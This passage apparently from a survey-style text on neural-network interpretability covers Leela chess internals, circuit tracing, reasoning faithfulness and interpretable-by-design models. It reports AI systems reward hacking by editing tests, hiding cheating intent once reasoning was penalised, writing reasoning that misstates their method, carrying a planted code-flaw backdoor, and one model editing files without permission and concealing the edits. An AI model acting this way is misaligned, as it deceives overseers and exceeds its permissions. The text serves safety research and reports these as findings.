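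Jenner and colleagues were right that look-ahead exists in Leela and affects its output. But someone who had found only the look-ahead algorithm would have wrongly predicted that Leela plays these sacrifices and checkmates. Predicting the move also requires knowing what else in the network can override the algorithm, and in which positions. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a network can't find the right one. Researchers have reported similar overrides in language models.

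### What changes when the search comes back

Nearly all of these experiments test a network without search, but Leela normally plays with it. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to find their concepts, and Sandmann and colleagues turned Leela's search back on to see what happened to the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann's group also tested a version of Leela that took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

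| Search limit (positions) | Correct first move, normal network | Correct first move, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 32 | 78% | 86% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% |
| 800 | 98% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 99% | 99% |

Before search, the normal network solves none of these puzzles, because the set contains only puzzles it gets wrong. Search corrects nearly all of its errors, because it eventually tries the neglected move and the value estimates are usually right. Someone who understood only the network could explain its wrong move but would still mispredict what the engine plays.

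The last layer also helps in some positions. On the puzzles that the full network solves, the second-to-last layer finds the right move only 77 percent of the time without search. The last layer's preference for safe moves seems to suit most positions and do harm in a minority. The training objective did not favor that preference in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data, it put 93 percent of its visits on the correct move on average.

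Explaining a move by the complete engine would mean explaining how hundreds or thousands of network outputs combine. The search is readable, but most of what happens inside the network is not. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 of its 360 attention heads as following the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. This describes which squares those heads take information from, but not all the information they pass on. The replacement layers for BT4 capture more than 60 percent of the variation in each step's output, but they may miss nearly 40 percent in the worst steps, which are attention steps in the middle layers. The missing part could contain whatever determines a particular move.

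Lin and colleagues' replacements also contain about 490,000 features (2 × 15 × 16,384), of which they tested 21 against exact rules. They chose those 21 as examples, and many others may be just as clear. For now, people have to do much of the checking by hand, because language models still struggle to label the features reliably, even when they receive the board and the squares where a feature is active.

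## Understanding language models from their internals and their written reasoning

Researchers who study chess networks can write an exact rule for "an opposing knight" and have a computer check whether a feature follows it. They can also use Stockfish or a tablebase to judge the network's moves. Writing a letter of condolence involves no board or legal moves and usually has no single correct answer, so if a researcher decides that one of a language model's features represents sympathy, no program can confirm it.

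### What makes language models harder to read, and what makes them easier

Concepts in language depend on context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The survey adds that a model may use concepts that people have no words for.

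Like Leela's network, language models store several features in the same neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*. The made-up example below stores three features in two neurons.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a passage is only about tax law, the two neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each value by the matching number in the feature's row and adds the results. This gives about 1 for tax law and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and the network can set the negative results to zero. If the passage is about tax law and also in French, the layer gets only 0.5 for each of those features. The scheme works well as long as few features are active at once, which is normally true of text. But neuron 1 is used to represent all three features, so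 it is hard to interpret by itself.

Size is a further obstacle. Lin and colleagues' replacement layers for a Leela network had about 490,000 features. A similar replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, had 30 million. A person who spent one minute on each of those 30 million features would need about 250 working years. Many newer models also send each token through only a few of their many small networks, known as experts. If a researcher changes the activations in one layer, later layers may use different experts, making it hard to tell whether the researcher's change or the switch of experts altered the output.

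In other ways, language models are easier to study. People can read the passages that activate a feature without first learning to play chess well. The models can also write out their steps and answer questions about them, which Leela can't do. But these answers may not be true, as a simple addition problem shows.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular words. Their method, *circuit tracing*, starts with the replacement model, in which the 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward steps. They keep the original model's attention weights for the prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's. Then they calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features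 and the next token, remove the weak links and group similar features by hand. The result is a graph of the steps from the prompt to one token.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main routes that run side by side.

| Stage | Route for the rough size | Route for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the features detect | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
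| What they contribute | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the two routes together give 95. The same approach gives the right answer for any sum if the rough estimate is off by less than 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in school. The graph for this conversation contained the same rough and exact features as before, and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because correct sums lowered its loss, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and nothing in training required its explanations to match its method.

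The difference could matter for predicting the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but a model whose rough estimate came out above 100 could answer 105.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model could find the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, because the researchers could work out the new last digit in advance. They still don't know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

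### How much of the model the tracing covered

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough figure based on their own judgement, and the examples they published were successes. They say that even in those, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

In one of the clearest successes, researchers traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation was correct but incomplete.

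The graphs were harder to interpret for more difficult questions. In one prompt, a man had become tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles were swelling. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which can help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. The researchers found features for both conditions but couldn't tell whether the model was comparing them or had simply linked heart trouble with chest pain.

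Each graph also explains just one token. A model that spends an hour fixing a program produces many thousands of tokens, and the reason for a bad decision may be spread across them. Outside researchers can look for better methods because Anthropic released its tools for models with public parameters, as its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes. But according to Barez and colleagues, training the replacement features for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics processors.

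### What the methods establish and how they fail

Barez and colleagues sort the field's methods by the evidence they provide. The table gives the main ones.

| Method | What a good result establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain some information | The model may not use it |
| Extracted features | Certain patterns recur and people can describe them | A feature may belong to the replacement and not to the model |
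| Circuit tracing with interventions | Some internal steps affect an output | Other routes may produce the same output |
| Steering | Changing the activations changes behavior | The change may fail on new kinds of input, with no warning |
| Asking the model | A possible explanation to test | The answer may sound right and be false |

Careful researchers can settle on the wrong explanation even for tiny networks trained on exact mathematics, where they can check every answer. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how such networks had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for instance to find the result of two rotations in a row. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that covered them.

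The survey's central question is whether understanding models makes them safer. Barez and colleagues say many researchers assume it does, but that this is "largely untested". They ask whether the same result is possible without looking inside a model, and sometimes it apparently is. One method that uses a model's internals, PISCES, finds the features linked to a dangerous subject, such as biological toxins, and edits the parameters that produce them. It reduced models' accuracy on the chosen subjects to near chance and left their general abilities intact, although unusual prompts may still draw out some of the knowledge.

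Another team removed such material from the training text, which didn't require understanding the model's internals. Their model, with 6.9 billion parameters, still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 further training steps on text about biological threats. PISCES remains useful for existing models, whose training data developers can no longer filter. For controlling behavior in general, the survey reports that plain written instructions often work better than changing activations.

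Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, because the network may have a second one that takes over when researchers disable the first. Methods are also hard to compare, because one team may measure how well features reproduce the activations while another measures how much of an output a circuit explains. Barez and colleagues regard the lack of shared tests as one of the field's most pressing problems.

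### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what to aim for. Supporters of *ambitious interpretability*, such as Leo Gao, want to reverse-engineer models completely. They propose starting with loose standards and tightening them as methods improve, until the standards require a circuit to be both necessary and sufficient for the behavior it is meant to explain. Supporters of *pragmatic interpretability*, such as Neel Nanda, choose safety problems they can study on today's models and use whatever methods work, including ones that ignore the internals.

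A typical pragmatic project dealt with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognized that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test may behave differently with real users. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations linked to this recognition, suppressed that direction and tested the model again. They didn't need to know how the model recognizes a test. But suppressing the direction may have changed other things too, so the second test might not show how the model normally behaves.

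In another project, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. This shows that access helps, but it is weaker evidence of how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

The ambitious camp mainly objects that such tools can't rule anything out. A tool that finds planted goals may miss a goal that arose by itself, or one in a model capable enough to hide it. The pragmatic camp replies that complete understanding may never come. Results so far are mostly from small networks, while the models people use keep growing, and effort spent on complete understanding can't go to safeguards that work now.

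The pragmatic camp has the better case for the leading models of 2026, since nobody can fully explain any of them, but this doesn't answer the criticism. The disagreement comes down to whether future failures will resemble the ones researchers can plant and study today. Tested tools may be enough if they do, but if capable models fail in new ways, success on planted goals will be poor evidence of safety. Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by training models to be readable from the start.

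### Written reasoning as an interface

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each new token can draw on all the text so far, so the reasoning works as an interface between earlier and later steps inside a learned system, and people can read it too. But no engineer has specified what the words must mean, which Schuler and colleagues would require for an interface between modules.

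There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. In a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. It can add 36 and 59 in one pass without writing anything down, so its explanation can be anything that sounds plausible. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that explanations are more faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task.

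Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always A. This made the models choose A more often. The explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and didn't mention the pattern. In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

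Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both models mentioned the hints less often on harder questions than on easier ones. But a model can use such a hint without writing any steps, so the test provides little evidence about tasks in which it needs the written reasoning.

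Circuit tracing can show what happens inside the model in such a case. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and the user said they had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but the traced circuit showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 5 × 0.8 = 4.

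A model's written reasoning can reveal misconduct even when it leaves things out. A common form of misconduct is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by changing a program's tests so that they always pass. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as it wrote code. Although GPT-4o was the weaker model, it could catch far more reward hacking this way than by checking only o3-mini's actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about its intention to cheat but kept cheating.

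### The penalty Google applied by accident

Google came across the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

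| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk, when it had grown. If the model took 100 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, the 26 percent rise would bring the total to 126 by the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. These figures are rough, because signs of hacking in a solution aren't a count of hacks.

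In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though it is a single comparison between small runs. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Even with the penalty, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks at the end of training.

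Written reasoning could become less useful for other reasons. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet. This ability makes it less reassuring when the model's reasoning shows nothing wrong, although a model that can leave something out won't necessarily do so unprompted. OpenAI is reportedly using a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat some of its layers before it writes the next token. This would let the model do more of its work without writing anything down, although no one has reported that it has made the written reasoning less faithful in practice.

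### What people can explain, predict and detect

Predictions from a model's internals work best over very short stretches of text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features at that point, the model was less likely to choose the word. So they could tell where the line was heading before the model wrote it. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they don't know whether the model had no plan in the others or their tools missed it.

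No one can predict in this way how a leading model will act over a long task. Knowing that a model has the right information isn't enough to predict what it will do, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which language models gave false answers with high certainty even though they had the correct information.

Detection has made more progress. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, but a simple probe on the model's activations could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Given a random prompt of each kind, the probe would score the one that triggers the flaws higher more than 99 percent of the time.

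In everyday use, most of such a detector's alarms could be false. Suppose it catches 99 percent of dangerous responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and one response in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million responses, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Developers would need a second, more careful check. The researchers had also planted the flaw themselves, and one that arose naturally might look different.

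Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept those edits out of the project's change history. Features linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active while it did this. The model's actions already revealed the concealment, and the features only helped researchers interpret them. In another case, a tool that translates activations into words produced phrases about what a grader was likely to check, although the model's written reasoning didn't mention the grader. Such translations can be wrong too, so researchers have to test them by changing the activations.

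A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly where they looked, for instance by reporting that they found no circuit for deception among the 10 percent of connections with the strongest effects. There could still be one among the other 90 percent, or in the parts of the model that the replacement features fail to capture.

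## Training networks to be interpretable, and what it costs

Nothing in ordinary training makes a network keep each idea in one place, so some researchers have changed the training. The network still learns by itself, but within limits meant to make the result readable. Rudin argued for a similar approach to models that predict rearrest or illness. Researchers have begun to measure how much such limits reduce the performance of language models.

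### Transformers with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. A weight of zero means that two parts of the network aren't connected. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table of parameters and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Spreading an idea across many neurons is hard when each neuron has so few connections, so this method encourages the network to represent each idea in a few places.

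The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, because the model did much worse on the task when the researchers froze only the circuit.

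The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The network then closes the quotation with a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

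A second circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list may have to end with two closing brackets in a row. The model gives each opening bracket a positive value, averages this over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens might give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens the average would be only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to recognize long nested lists, and it did. They also made it mistake a simple list for a nested one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

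The researchers predicted what the model would get wrong, which is better evidence that they understood it than a tidy diagram. But they chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. The parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so they may well have other functions that nobody has identified.

### The price of sparsity

Gao's team plotted how well each model predicted code against the size of its circuits. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, larger models made better predictions and had smaller circuits. For example, a model with 10 million nonzero weights out of 10 billion has more freedom in where to put its connections than one with 10 million out of 1 billion, and it has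 fewer connections per neuron.

The larger model also takes much more computation to run, because graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers and save little work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. At that rate, matching a model that trains in a day would take between three months and three years on the same hardware. They think the method can improve a lot, but they don't expect it ever to match the leading models. They have also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

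Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. The researchers trained a small sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with a translator between them at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close with the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. The researchers want to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger ordinary models.

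### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote small programs describing those places. For example, removing one weight from a model trained on children's stories mainly changed its predictions around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

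To test a description, they put the weight back only in the places it described:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only in those places − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If putting the weight back in the described places lowers the loss to 2.002, recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 80 percent. The researchers also put the weight back everywhere except those places, which should recover almost nothing. A description passed if recovery was at least 75 percent in the first test and at most 25 percent in the second. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a description that always applies would give full recovery without explaining anything.

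| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training text. By the stricter measure, the sparse one had about six times as many explainable weights as the other. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. But most of the weights that remained after heavy pruning had no reliable short description. Some may have failed because the language model described them poorly. Even a good description covers only when a weight matters, so people would still have to work out what the weight contributes in those cases.

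### Concept bottlenecks

Sparsity leaves people to find out what each part means. In a *concept bottleneck*, the designers choose the meanings first and make the network pass its information through them:

input → concepts → output

A trained network estimates how strongly each concept applies to the input. The output is usually a weighted sum of those estimates, much like Shannon's evaluation function. Suppose a language model with only three concepts has to continue "The surgeon closed the wound with". The numbers below are made up.

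| Concept | How strongly it applies | Weight for "stitches" | Weight for "butter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.9 | 4 | −2 |
| Cooking | 0.1 | −1 | 5 |
| Storytelling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores are

stitches: 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.8

butter: −0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −1.0

The model scores "stitches" higher, and people can see that the medicine concept is the reason. If they change the concepts by hand, setting medicine to 0 and cooking to 1, "stitches" scores −0.7 and "butter" scores 5.3.

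Now suppose the text is "Dr. Okafor washed her hands. Then Dr." The next word should be "Okafor", but the three concepts would have the same values whatever the surgeon was called. Adding concepts for surgery or hygiene wouldn't help, because a model of open text has to track names, numbers, spelling and grammar in endless combinations that no list of topics covers. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, point out that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information the task needs. Many designers therefore add a second channel without named concepts. This recovers performance, but the output may then depend on information in the second channel rather than on the named concepts. One system, CB-LLM, tries to prevent this by training the second channel to contain no information about the named concepts.

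### Steerling-8B

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs published a much larger concept bottleneck. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. To create the concepts, the researchers had another language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags by meaning, threw out incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. One of the resulting concepts is "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

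The concepts come after the transformer's last layer. Steerling splits that layer's output into three parts, so the score of each possible next word is also a sum of three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learned its 101,196 unnamed concepts without labels. The remainder is whatever the named and unnamed concepts leave out, so the sum of all three is always exact. Training penalized the model when it predicted the wrong words or concepts, when the unnamed concepts failed to reproduce what the named ones missed, and when the two sets overlapped. The researchers sometimes switched off the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. In the finished model, each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

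Madsen and colleagues report that adding concepts carries a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. They also say that Steerling's average score is within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. Guide Labs has an interest in both claims because it offers Steerling through a product called Clarity, but it has published enough detail for others to check much of what it says.

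### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction comes from concepts with

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Steerling's average concept contribution is 87.6 percent, which includes unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contribute 2 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 87.5 percent, but only 25 percent of the total comes from named concepts. The same figure would also fit a model in which nearly all of the concept contribution came from named concepts. So at least 12 percent of the average prediction bypasses the named concepts, and the true share could be much higher.

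Even the remainder matters more than its size suggests. When the researchers trained a smaller model without it, the model chose the correct continuation of a passage about 31 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the normal version. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so leaving out the remainder cut the model's lead over chance by nearly half.

The named concepts also appear only at the end of the network. A user can see that a concept like "surgery" raised the score of "stitches", but not how the 32 layers before it detected that the text was about surgery. For the sum 36 + 59, a concept such as "addition" could favor numbers in general, but something else has to pick out 95. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

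### Whether the labels are right

To check the labels, the researchers showed nine people the words most typical of 100 of the concepts. In 55 percent of the responses people recognized a clear concept, and in 17 percent they saw mostly noise. For 34 of these concepts, people also rated how well different labels fitted the words. The language model's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. This is good evidence that the labels describe the text as well as a person could, but it doesn't show how Steerling uses the concepts, because the study tested the labels only against text.

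The researchers had a language model rate how well each label in a random sample fit the words that its concept makes most likely in Steerling. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the words mostly fit and 3 means that a significant number are off topic. The average is decent, but people who rely on a particular explanation need to know whether its labels are among the bad ones.

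A concept can also encode information beyond its label, which researchers call *leakage*. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Turning the concept up or down would change the output exactly as predicted, but someone who checked a hiring decision for signs of gender would see only "sports". Training encourages leakage because extra information in a concept can help predict the next word. The distance a driving system reports can drift during joint training for the same reason.

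To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels during training. When it phased out this practice completely in a small test, the score for how well labels matched words stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when it did not. But when it phased it out late in Steerling's training, the score held steady, so the labels may be fairly stable once a model has learned them.

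Steering gives another test, since turning up a concept should make the model write about it. At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They then trained the model to respond to steering, and its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. So even with built-in concepts and this extra training, people's control over the model is still far from complete.

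Training the model to follow instructions then nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts, from 1.55 to 2.86. If both contain the same information, crediting a word to one of them is less informative. This is especially concerning because most people would use the instruction-following version.

### The performance cost at 8 billion parameters

Steerling is within about 10 percent of its peers before instruction training, but the gap is much larger afterwards.

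| Average test score | Steerling-8B | Average of peers | Best peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| After instruction training | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

Steerling is about 11 percent below its peers' average before instruction training and 26 percent below it afterwards. The peers, which include Llama 2 and Llama 3, are also old by late-2026 standards. But neither gap measures how much the concepts reduce performance, because the peers used more computation and different training methods and data. Measuring that requires two models that differ only in whether they have concepts.

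Guide Labs made such comparisons only with much smaller models. For models that write from left to right, each tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by about 13 percent without concepts and about 15 percent with them. These figures suggest that using concepts hurts performance less as models grow. But the part that handles concepts made up 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this held back the small models and makes the later improvement look steeper than it is.

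The computing budgets in the comparison also span a factor of only about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times more computation than the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller models. The results are compatible with a small, fixed performance penalty for interpretability, but they can't rule out one that grows with scale.

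They provide even less evidence about the largest models. GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than 20 times as many parameters as Steerling. The extra parameters should not be a problem, because the part that handles concepts makes up only 4 percent of Steerling and would make up less than 1 percent of a leading model. A more likely problem is that a more capable model would use more ideas that aren't on the list. If these went into the unnamed concepts, the model could perform just as well while a smaller share of its predictions came from named concepts. A comparison of test scores would not show this loss of interpretability.

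Steerling has also not been trained with reinforcement learning. Google's accidental penalty made a model's written reasoning less complete, and rewards might distort named concepts in a similar way. Madsen and colleagues suggest using concepts in the reward, so that training targets which concepts a model uses to make decisions. This could make its decisions easier to control, but training might also shift the real basis for those decisions into the unnamed concepts.

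### Light pressure and heavy pressure

Critics of this approach argue that neural networks work well because they are free to form their own concepts. In their view, pushing lightly for interpretability leaves a network almost as opaque as before, while pushing hard makes it less capable by limiting the concepts it can form.

The evidence so far mostly fits this objection. Weight sparsity constrains a network heavily. It let researchers fully explain a few simple mechanisms, but it took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary network. Steerling's constraints are much lighter, and its performance may have suffered little, but its layers are still opaque and an unknown share of each prediction isn't attributed to any named concept. Neither project has produced a model that is both competitive with the leading models and readable throughout.

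But the choice between performance and interpretability isn't that stark. Larger sparse models improved in both, and Steerling's concepts give people some information and control that they wouldn't otherwise have. A structure people can read can also help the network. Chessformer's design made it both stronger and easier to study, because its structure matched the game. If researchers found a structure that matched language as closely, making a model interpretable might not hurt its performance, and might even improve it. Sparse connections and a list of topics don't yet seem to be that structure.

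## Checking what a system does without understanding it

People can often check an answer without knowing how it was found. If a program that nobody understands reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it. The best case for tolerating black boxes rests on tasks like this. The check takes little work, gets no harder as the program grows, and works equally well whether the answer came from a careful program, a malicious program or a lucky guess. Explanations from inside a network are less dependable, since a feature's label may be only roughly right and another part of the network may override the mechanism that researchers found. A readable system can also be wrong, as Stockfish's old evaluation was about attacks on the king. An independent check, where one exists, is therefore better evidence than an explanation. How widely this argument applies depends on how many tasks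 have such a check.

### Leela against the tablebases

Tablebases can perfectly check moves in chess positions with few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that they play perfectly within their range, while engines find strong moves in any position but mostly without a guarantee. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check Leela's choice in every position where a wrong move could change the result, across nine types of three- and four-piece positions. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With three pieces, a strong Leela network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions. A search of 400 simulations removed all five, but some mistakes remained with four pieces.

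| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

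Across the six endings, the network alone was wrong in about 0.23 percent of positions, and with search it was wrong in about 1 in 29,000. Some of the remaining mistakes persisted through many simulations. In one position, two king moves win, but Leela chose a third that only draws and switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. In another, the network alone chose the winning move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a drawing one. This is the reverse of the cases where search restored a solution that had been overridden.

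Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, added some five-piece endings and tested both engines' networks without search. Leela's network chose a wrong move in 1.32 percent of won positions and 1.07 percent of drawn ones, and Stockfish's did so in 1.47 and 1.67 percent. The comparison may be unfair to Stockfish, because the researchers set its rating to the maximum of 2850, and using that setting may have caused some of its mistakes. Some of these mistakes were strange for such a strong program. When Stockfish had a queen and rook against a lone pawn and failed to keep the win, the pawn was under attack 87 percent of the time, and people rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn.

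### Why a winning record is not verification

Tables of solved positions don't cover most of a chess game, which starts with 32 pieces, but weaker checks are available. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests that compare the chess engine Leela's scores for positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. If Leela scores one at +0.4 and the other at −0.1, at least one score is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. If the scores agree, both may still be wrong.

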